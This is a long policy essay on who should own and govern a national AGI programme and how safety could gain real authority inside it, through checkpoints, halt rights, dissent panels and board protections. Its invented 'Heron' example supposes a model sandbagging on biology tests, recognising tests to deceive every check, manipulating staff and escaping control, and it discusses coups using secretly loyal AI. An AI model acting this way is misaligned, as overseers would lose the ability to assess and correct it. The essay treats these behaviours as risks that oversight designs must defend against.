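Secrecy would remove much of the outside pressure that accompanied the companies' halts. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and disclosed it before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Google reported its breaches after a newspaper asked questions, and Leike could explain his resignation in public. In a classified programme, an engineer who publicly explained a resignation might go to prison. If the programme's agents broke into an organisation's systems, the programme might also be unable to warn that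 organisation, because the warning would reveal what it was building.

A single programme would also lose the domestic rivals that make Amodei's Race to the Top work. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Anyone could also compare OpenAI's pause in August with Anthropic's refusal to slow down, and ask Anthropic to explain the difference. If one programme employed nearly everyone who could train a frontier model, engineers who disliked its precautions could not do the same work elsewhere in the country.

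Politicians would add deadlines that are harder to move than a company's. OpenAI could cancel an October release and lose some revenue and suffer some embarrassment. A president who has promised a result before an election has a fixed date to meet, and a programme may need to show Congress a success before the next vote on its budget. An agency might resist that pressure if the law gave it the power to block a training run, as Amodei proposes for private companies. But in a national programme, the government would be both the developer seeking permission and the authority deciding whether to grant it.

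## Who should own and run the programme

A government could run a national programme without being both the developer and the authority that gives the developer permission. Most proposals leave some of the work to private companies. The programme's legal form determines who employs the safety engineers, who learns what they find and who can act on it.

### Five forms of public control

The table lists five forms, ordered roughly from least to most state control over AI companies. A contractor-run laboratory comes early because it leaves existing companies alone, although the state owns the laboratory.

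| Form | Who employs the safety staff | Who sees test results | Who can stop a run | Main legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | The company | The company, and the agency if the contract says so | The company; the agency can stop only work it pays for | The terms both sides signed |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The contractor | The contractor and the agency | Either of them | The operating contract, and funding from Congress |
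| Public equity stake | The company | The company, unless the deal gives the state access | The company, unless the deal gives the state a veto | Company law, and the state's authority to buy shares |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | The company | The company, and the government if it orders reports | The company, in most cases | Orders must serve national defence |
| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | The government | Congress must authorise it, and owners must receive compensation |

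Under a research contract, the government specifies what it wants and a company builds it. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposed a large version of this, named after the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. The government would specify an AI system that can do ten years of AI research in one, and test whether companies had built it. It would also fund some speculative projects, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies. Laye is certain that this would produce such a system within a year, but gives no evidence for the date.

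Warp Speed supported the companies that developed the vaccines, but the Food and Drug Administration, a regulator outside the programme, decided whether to authorise them. Laye's outline lacks this safeguard. No American regulator has that power over AI models, so an AI programme would have to rely on its contracts. Many federal contracts let an official stop the work for up to 90 days, but the company could continue a similar training run with its own money.

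The United States designs its nuclear weapons in government-owned laboratories run by contractors. The Department of Energy owns Los Alamos, for example, and a consortium operates it and employs the staff. If an AI laboratory were set up this way, the state would own the processors and the model weights, so officials could shut down a training run themselves. The contractor could also pay more than civil-service salaries, which matters when companies compete for the same engineers. But if its fee depends on meeting the agency's targets, its managers will favour whatever the agency measures. The nuclear laboratories have an outside inspector, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988. The board can recommend changes, but the energy secretary can reject them.

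Buying shares gives a government less influence over safety than it might expect. The Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel but got no board seat. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel is a better model because it lets the government veto some corporate decisions. A golden share in an AI company that covered large training runs would let the state stop them, while private investors still owned nearly all of the company.

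The administration's power to make such deals is uncertain. Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescues but, according to Cato's Tad DeHaven, has not approved the recent stakes. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of the deals untested. Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes.

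The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of others, and it is the legal basis for the DX ratings that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for AI equipment. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act to require developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Compelling a company to change a model would be harder than compelling it to report information. Under the rules for rated orders, a supplier can refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or one from a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is a different product.

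Full nationalisation faces the highest legal barriers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Taking over a $1 trillion company would therefore cost as much as ten years of an Apollo-sized programme, and its engineers could still resign.

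### Soft nationalisation

A government can also gain control over AI companies gradually, without buying any of them. AI governance researchers call this soft nationalisation. For example, the government might require security clearances for some researchers, then restrict who may use the strongest models, and later allocate chips to projects it considers urgent. Each measure resembles ordinary regulation or procurement, but together they could give the government most of what it wants from ownership, such as military access to the best models and control over exports, without making it run consumer products such as chatbots.

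The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides this process into three stages:

1. Visibility: companies report their training runs, test results and incidents.
2. Conditional permission: the state restricts certain training runs, releases and users.
3. Operational integration: companies develop classified models, depend on defence contracts and give the government priority in a crisis.

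The Cairo Review expects the United States to keep its AI companies privately owned but treat them increasingly like defence contractors. An executive order of June 2026 belongs to the first stage of this shift. It set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

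The government soon went further and temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because it believed someone had found a way past the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision, and nobody had clear authority to make it. In this case the state was more cautious than the developer, so officials do not always want fewer limits.

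Soft nationalisation creates a problem for safety because different agencies gain different powers for different reasons. One official may see the test results, another may control the contracts, and a third may be able to call the company's chief executive, but none of them is responsible for whether a training run is safe. A country could build most of a national programme this way without ever deciding how much priority to give safety.

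China has less reason to seize its AI companies, because it can already steer them through registration rules, Party channels and access to computing power. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could also drive away the researchers who make a laboratory valuable. A combined mission in China would therefore probably rely on private firms too, but those firms would be much less able to refuse the state.

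### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Anthropic's AI model, Claude, than Anthropic did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes both positions. Anthropic did not think Claude could yet be used safely in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said that it had to be the one to decide what its AI tools could safely do.

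The court's later ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes how the dispute developed. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out the two disputed uses. That autumn, the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

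On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He warned that if it refused, he would designate it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply, which would have meant treating the same company as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

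Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts ruled differently. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The statute in that case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which did not describe Anthropic. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the company's exclusion from the department's systems and contract work under the other statute, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court found that the second statute requires no bad motive, so it did not dispute Anthropic's good faith.

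On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

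The appeals court's reasoning could affect safety engineering well beyond this dispute. The statute covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The two judges in the majority applied this to training a model to refuse certain tasks, because the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product and not why, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Much alignment work consists of such training. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier for a safeguard it added in good faith, provided the department reasonably considers the safeguard a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a US company that openly builds in safety restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic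 Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The courts also differed on whether Anthropic could enforce its limits. The California court found that the limits for the department were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not see how the department used its models. The appeals court's majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused requests from government users. The California court described one such episode, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Both findings can be true, because a company can train a model to refuse some tasks before delivery and still have no control over how a customer uses it afterwards.

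The department had a serious argument. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know in advance whether a system will work, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

But the department was claiming the right to decide two different things. The first was whether a use is legitimate, which is mainly for elected officials and courts to decide. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was largely about legitimacy. The second was whether Claude was reliable enough to choose human targets by itself, which depends on test results that the developer understands best. In a co-equal mission, officials could decide that autonomous weapons are lawful and desirable, but they could not overrule engineers who found a particular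 model unfit to control them.

The dispute shows what a supplier can lose by raising an objection. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and those suppliers now know how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which will advise the president on AI risks. However, the dispute was about how the military would use a finished model, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon would skip tests for loss of control during training.

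### The ownership proposals of 2026

Several politicians and writers proposed public ownership of AI companies in 2026, mostly to share the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to own 50 percent of the large companies. On June 5, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

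Anthropic chose a private alternative. In October it committed 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholder approval, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The fund can make donations or pay groups of people directly, and it gives the government no say in how Anthropic trains its models.

A stake would give the government a financial reason to oppose delays. If a company worth $1 trillion lost a tenth of its value after halting a training run, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose $5 billion, and one with 50 percent would lose $50 billion. The larger stake would also give the government far more power to order the halt. Public ownership on Sanders's scale could give officials strong authority over safety and a strong motive not to use it. The Minerals Management Service had a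 similar conflict, because it inspected the same rigs it collected royalties from. DeHaven made a similar objection about competition, comparing a government that owns shares to a referee with a stake in one of the teams.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders propose nationalising the two companies only if they fail financially. Congress would then turn their research into national laboratories, and regional bodies would run their data centres like public utilities. The laboratories would aim to make AI useful to society instead of building AGI, and would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public.

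Of these proposals, only this one would remove the race from the mission. Its condition seemed unlikely to be met in late 2026, when investors had just paid tens of billions of dollars for Anthropic's shares. Schneier and Sanders also want civil-service pay, and accept that some employees would leave. Safety engineers might join any private AI companies that survived elsewhere, leaving the public laboratories with less of the expertise they needed.

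Adam Thierer rejects all these forms of ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets show which ideas work because many companies can try different ones. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

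His argument applies to safety methods as well as products. If every laboratory had to use one official monitoring system, they would all share its flaws, whereas competing companies might find better designs. But markets discover what works partly through failure, which is too dangerous when one failure could be irreversible. The number of competitors may also fall whatever the government does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that by 2030 the largest training data centres could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which only a few companies or governments could afford.

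### One project or several

A government that wanted more control could merge its country's leading AI projects into one. Security is one reason to do so. Suppose that four companies each have a 20 percent chance of losing their model weights to spies in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. A single project with the same defences would face a 20 percent risk, and it could probably afford better defences. But it would also attract the spies who had previously divided their attention among four targets, and a successful thief would get all four companies' combined work.

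A central project would also be easier to pause, because it would have no domestic competitors to overtake it. But an agency with the legal power to halt all the companies at once could achieve an equally complete pause without merging them, though it would have more sites to inspect.

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI research organisation Forethought, tentatively opposed a single Western project because she thought it would clearly concentrate power. She considered its effects on racing and security uncertain.

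Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a few leaders might not need them. The paper identifies three main risks: AI systems that are loyal to their institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties planted during training, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

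A single project directly increases the third risk and makes the second harder to detect. When several companies have comparable models, one company's model can help search another's for hidden loyalties, and a government can buy from more than one supplier. In a single project, a corrupt director could control both the suspect model and the tools for examining it.

Safety engineering can make the first risk worse, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey an illegal order. Whoever runs a combined mission therefore has to decide whom its systems should obey and what they should refuse. They could train the systems to refuse to help anyone seize power unlawfully, and have outside experts check for hidden loyalties. A contract that allows all lawful uses would not, in principle, forbid such refusals. But a model might wrongly refuse a lawful order, and after the appeals court's ruling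 its supplier could lose military business as a result. Congress could protect suppliers by writing the required refusals into law.

### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes a large, jointly controlled project in which the United States would build frontier AI with leading Western companies and democratic allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and members of the European Union. His model is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which an American company builds with money and parts from allied countries. Partners that contribute more get earlier access and more of the technology. He admits that the aircraft is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

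Belfield compared this partnership with private projects and a purely national one. In his ranking, 1 is best.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are one researcher's judgments. They don't show how far apart the options are, so an allied project could rank first for peacefulness and still alarm China. Belfield excludes China from the partnership because he thinks a joint US-Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. Like any merger on one side of the rivalry, the partnership could leave the two sides as hostile as before.

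The partnership's main advantage for safety is that several governments would have to agree. Allies also have some bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML makes equipment that advanced chip factories need and TSMC in Taiwan makes many of the chips. Belfield describes a technical way to share authority in a related proposal for controlling chips. The processors for a training run would start only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key, so each party would have a veto.

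Suppose four governments can each veto a planned run, and each has a 40 percent chance of noticing if it is unsafe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one refuses an unsafe run is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. But if each also wrongly refuses 5 percent of safe runs, together they block about 19 percent of them. The extra vetoes would add much less safety if all four governments relied on the same American test results, because they would then tend to miss the same flaws. Each ally would therefore need its own experts with direct access to the models.

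### Forms that suit a combined mission

Research contracts with several companies are the best starting point, because they keep safety engineers close to training and leave more than one organisation able to object. They suit a combined mission only if a law also lets someone outside the programme stop dangerous training runs, including those a company funds itself. Suppliers would also need protection from punishment for reporting that a model is unfit for a use the government wants. Otherwise, a company that reports a fault could lose its contract to a competitor that doesn't.

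A government-owned laboratory run by a contractor suits work that is too dangerous or too secret for companies to do at their own sites. Its inspectors would need the power to halt work, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lacks. The contractor's fee shouldn't depend on finishing training runs. At least one other developer or allied government should have models good enough to check the laboratory's.

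The Defense Production Act is useful for obtaining test results but should not be used to remove safeguards. A golden share could add a veto without giving the Treasury a large interest in a company's profits, but its holder must be independent of the officials who want the model. A partnership with allied countries would spread that veto more widely, provided they can use it without losing access to the technology.

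Full nationalisation is the least suitable form, because it puts the engineers, the evidence and the power to stop the work under one government that may also want to use the AI as a weapon. It might become necessary if companies could not protect models that a thief could use to cause a catastrophe. Even then, Congress would need to give someone outside the programme the access to find faults and the authority to act on them.

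## How to give safety real authority inside the programme

A veto held outside the programme is only useful if its holder learns of a danger in time, and people inside will usually see it first, such as an engineer watching a training run or a tester with a strange result. The programme needs rules about who must hear their warning, who can stop the work meanwhile, and who decides when it restarts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, offers the fullest design for such rules. She assumes that the US government has put AGI development into one project under its direct control and asks how to make that project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should do this.

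### The seven features

The design, which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, has seven parts:

1. Information escalation: technical teams report dangerous capabilities on a schedule and in emergencies, and staff have a protected way to dissent.
2. Pause protocols: staff and leaders can halt a training run, and the project must pass formal checkpoints.
3. Board oversight: a civilian board of technical experts has legal power to approve or forbid the riskiest steps.
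4. Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks whether the safety methods work, and another estimates how much risk remains.
5. A geopolitics division: analysts track rival states and plan for crises such as stolen model weights, a threat of war or an attempted coup by insiders.
6. A verification project: engineers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI, such as chips that refuse forbidden computations.
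7. A plan for automated research: the board limits how much authority AI systems get over AI research and how far they may speed it up.

Although the programme is meant to win a race, Hastings-Woodhouse includes a verification project so that the government can give up the race if it turns out that the programme can't build AGI safely. The verification team could work outside the secret core, for example at the Energy Department's Sandia laboratory, because verification methods reveal little about the models. It could also work with rivals, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 when they jointly tested seismic methods for monitoring nuclear tests.

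If AI systems made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, so a project with 20 reviewers might need 600. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore cap the speed-up at a level that human reviewers can keep up with. Amodei's proposed waiting period for AI companies has a similar purpose.

### From the engineer to the President

Technical teams would report to the leadership regularly, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever a model showed an ability on a list written in advance or effective compute grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more processors. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's rules called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Under those rules, a hundredfold increase would trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic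 and two at Google DeepMind.

The level of ability that triggers a report should be well below the level that triggers a halt, so that leaders have time to prepare. For example, a team might have to report a model that helps a trained biologist with one difficult step in making a weapon, and stop work on a model that could guide an amateur through every step.

Each report goes to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, the auditors and the risk monitors, which makes it harder for one manager to hide bad news. Hastings-Woodhouse would model emergency reporting on CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver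 a message in under ten minutes.

The auditors and risk monitors would use the same report differently. A risk monitor might estimate that the next step has a 2 percent chance of ending in loss of control. An auditor might find that the tests behind this estimate can't detect a model that hides its abilities. Neither team would decide what to do about the risk, because people who have to justify a decision may adjust their estimate to fit it. In 1983 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, recommended a clear distinction between assessing risk and managing it. It did not recommend separate staff for the two tasks, because it feared that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers separate teams with weekly meetings.

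The board would then approve or forbid the step. It would judge only technical safety and leave strategic questions, such as whether to negotiate with China, to the rest of the government. She admits that the two can't be cleanly separated, since fear of a rival can affect how much risk a technical expert will accept.

The design is much stronger on authority than on the other tests of co-equal safety. It includes little detail on how much money and computing power the safety teams would get, or who could dismiss their leader.

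### One model at four checkpoints

The project has to persuade the board with a safety case four times during a model's life. Suppose the project plans a model called Heron, with four times the effective compute of its predecessor. The board has five members, and four votes make a supermajority. These details are invented, because Hastings-Woodhouse requires a supermajority without fixing its size and leaves the project to specify most of the evidence.

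The board first votes before pre-training, when the plans are final but the processors are still idle. The pre-training team presents the safety case, which covers how earlier models' dangerous abilities grew with compute, what Heron will probably be able to do, and how the project will protect the weights from spies. The team also halts a small training run in front of the board, which is better evidence than a written shutdown procedure. Four members vote yes and the run begins. The evidence is weakest at this vote, because new abilities can surprise even a model's developers, but a refusal here also wastes the least money and work.

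Some months later the project has a raw model, Heron, that predicts text well but has not been trained as an agent. Before that training starts, the post-training team presents a new case. The case now includes measurements, such as the results of "limit evals", which test for abilities that could cause large-scale damage. It also describes the tasks and graders that will shape Heron's behaviour. Heron shows little knowledge of biological weapons, but an auditor notices that it did worse than its predecessor on easy biology questions. Two board members suspect that it underperformed deliberately and vote no, leaving three votes in favour, which is too few to proceed. After a month of tests to draw out hidden abilities, the board approves the training by four votes to one.

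The third checkpoint comes before anyone in the project uses Heron for real work. The research team that wants to use it asks for permission to have it write monitoring software and help design its own successor. The team must present deception test results, monitors that cover every session, and an emergency plan in case a danger appears after use begins. The board decides on each use separately. It approves the monitoring software unanimously, but only three members support work on the successor, which is a majority but too few for approval.

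Half a year later, the same team wants Heron to start its own experiments on 10,000 processors. The team presents logs of everything Heron has done so far, and evidence that the limits on its access hold when other AI agents attack them. The request again needs four votes. The board would repeat this step whenever someone wanted to give Heron internet access, more data or more computing power. The rules have to set the size at which a request needs a vote, and count related requests together, or staff could split one large expansion into ten small ones.

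Someone also has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board set an acceptable level for each kind of risk, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Suppose the board's limit for loss of control is 0.1 percent per step, and the risk monitors put the risk between 0.05 and 2 percent. Under her rule, the builders must show that the risk is below the limit. They have not, so Heron cannot go ahead. If the objectors instead had to show that the risk was above the limit, Heron would go ahead on the same evidence, so the burden of proof may matter more than the exact limit.

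### Who can stop a run

Checkpoints don't help if a danger appears halfway through training. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt training, and would involve more senior people the longer the halt lasts.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | A worker tells the person on duty, who halts the run |
| Within about an hour | The worker's written reasons go to the compliance and risk teams |
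| Several hours later, if the threat is credible | The board and a senior official in the executive branch take up the case |
| After that | The board extends the halt, or hears a safety case and votes by supermajority to resume |

Senior staff would take turns on duty, and whoever was on duty would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The President could also order an immediate halt, for example if a rival threatened war over the project. That order would go through the person on duty, because Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centre cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch.

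This makes one person a weak point. She could fall ill, come under pressure from the director or press a switch that fails, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026. The project would need a second person on duty, regular drills and a separate way to cut the power.

The design also has two gaps. First, it requires senior approval to extend a halt, which suggests that a run could restart simply because no senior official responded. A safer rule would keep the run stopped until someone with authority had examined the evidence. Second, if the President stops a run for diplomatic reasons, a board of technical experts can't judge whether those reasons still apply, so the run should restart only when both the President and the board agree.

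Other industries already give junior staff this kind of power. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew members to challenge their captains. Under a 1980 Supreme Court ruling, American workers may refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but the ruling protects only the person who refuses. An engineer who declined to work on Heron would keep her job, but the run would continue, so a right to stop the run needs its own law.

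If runs are easy to halt, they are also easy to sabotage. A spy could pretend to be worried, and an engineer who opposed the project could stop every run. But a one-hour halt takes up about 0.04 percent of a 100-day run, plus the time needed to restart it. If someone stopped the run for an hour every day, the project would lose about 4 percent of its training time, and that person would soon have to explain why. Forged evidence that led to a halt of several months would do far more damage, so longer halts need more senior approval.

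Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more cautious version, in which staff can only ask the compliance or risk team for a halt. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly a model could escape control. Some researchers think a system might improve itself drastically within hours or even minutes. This is speculative, but nobody has ruled it out, and a short mistaken halt would do much less harm than a model escaping control.

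### Dissent and whistleblowing

Some disagreements need to be resolved before an accident happens but don't justify an emergency stop. For example, an engineer may think that the project's standard test for deception is useless. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a panel investigate the engineer's concern and respond to it, based on a procedure for Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out rules for handling dissent. The dissenter submits a written statement, either directly or through a manager who keeps her name confidential. A panel, normally of three people including one from a list she provides, then reviews the evidence. The chair can't be her immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss, and as far as possible nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed policy. The panel reports to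 a senior manager, who makes the decision.

The procedure forces the agency to investigate and give reasons, but the dissenter can still lose for bad reasons, because the panel's conclusions don't bind the manager. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* also complains that a dissenter who picks only one of at least three panel members can never have a sympathetic majority. Still, panels sometimes agree with dissenters. The group's *Obstruction of Injustice* describes a staff member who objected after a 2017 inspection found five violations at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska. He argued that no rule covered the supposed violations, and the panel supported him. An AI engineer could likewise use such a procedure to challenge needless caution, so capability teams might find the procedure more acceptable.

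The commission's slowness is a greater problem. It aims to decide a case within 135 business days and an appeal within another 77, or more than nine months in all. It can move faster when safety requires it, but OpenAI had planned only about a month between releasing Astra and its successor. An AI project would need deadlines measured in days. It would also need to let contractors appeal, because they might employ most of its engineers. The commission does not allow this.

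Fear of reprisals can stop people from using even a good procedure. In a 2000 audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found such fear among the commission's staff. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants stronger legal protection. In 2025, she found it unclear whether whistleblower law covered employees who used an internal dissent channel. A separate law protected contractors who reported "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who thinks that a model has a 5 percent chance of escaping may struggle to prove that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse favours a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

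### Why four checks may be little better than one

Heron passed four checkpoints, but how much assurance that provides depends partly on whether the checks miss the same defects. Suppose each check misses a dangerous defect half the time. If the checks fail independently, the chance that a defect passes all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If every check misses the same defects, the chance is 50 percent, because the last three checks catch nothing that the first one missed.

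Reality is probably somewhere in between. Let c be the share of defects that none of the checks can see, and m the chance that any one check misses one of the others. Each check still misses half of all defects if

c + (1 − c)m = 0.5

and the share that passes all four is

c + (1 − c)m⁴

| Defects invisible to every check (c) | Defects that pass all four |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 22% |
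| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% |

The project can't solve this by adding more checks of the same kind. If 20 percent of defects are invisible to those checks, ten of them still let through 20 percent, compared with 22 percent for four. If a fifth check used a different method and caught half of what the first four missed, only 11 percent would get through.

Under this design, the board, the auditors and the risk monitors could fail together, because all three might rely on tests run by the same technical teams, much as allied governments share one set of American test results. A model that recognised those tests could deceive all three at every checkpoint. The auditors therefore need their own testers and processors, and some tests that the builders have never seen. The auditors should also use methods that don't depend on the model's answers, such as examining its internal workings or planting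 known defects in a copy to see whether the checks find them. The project could also use the planted defects to estimate c roughly, but only for defects that someone has thought of.

### Capturing or replacing the board

A binding board would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted the project to go faster. Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's membership on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The President appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. With a four-vote rule, a full board could not approve a run with one party's votes alone.

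But a government can weaken a board by leaving seats empty. The nuclear board has not had all five members since 2017, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In January 2025 it fell to two members, one fewer than it needs for a quorum. Once it has gone a year without a quorum, it can't issue the formal recommendations that the energy secretary has to answer. One of the two members left in October 2025 (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025), and the board's letterhead still named only one member in April 2026.

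An AI board with the power of approval would have one advantage over the nuclear board, which can lose its members while the weapons plants keep working. If a training run needs four votes, a board with one member can't approve anything, so a President who wants the run has a reason to fill the empty seats. This works only if the law requires four votes however many of the five seats are filled. If it required four-fifths of the members in office, a single remaining member could approve Heron.

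In June 2026 the Supreme Court also made members of independent boards easier to dismiss. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled a 1935 precedent and held, by six votes to three, that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The Court left room for protection from such dismissals only where an agency "exercises no part of the executive power" (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, 2026). The closest model for an AI board with binding powers is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics think the ruling could be used against that commission too.

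A board that can forbid a federal training run very probably exercises executive power, so the President could dismiss members who voted no. Members of a purely advisory board might keep their protection from dismissal, but the board couldn't stop a run. Congress can reduce the danger by requiring four of the board's five members to approve a run. If the President dismissed two opponents, the remaining three members could not approve it until the Senate had confirmed a replacement. According to GAO, nomination and confirmation took more than a year for both of the nuclear board's members in 2025. If the law also barred temporary members, dismissals would delay the run instead of speeding it up. A friendly Senate could still confirm new members quickly, and Congress could change the law.

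The choice of experts creates a subtler risk of capture. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them would work for the project or have friends who did. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose people with particular knowledge of catastrophic risks, drawn from government testers and independent groups such as METR and Redwood. But she also cites a survey in which people who knew more about such risks tended to take them more seriously, so supporters of the project could reasonably complain that the selection favours pessimists. A mixed board, with some members who had recently trained large models, would be harder to dismiss as biased, and the supermajority rule would still let two worried members block a run.

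### What secrecy would hide

Secrecy would keep most journalists, outside researchers and foreign governments from checking the board's work. Hastings-Woodhouse relies partly on inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it and would report regularly to Congress, and then to the public with secret material removed. Few auditors understand AI, so she suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

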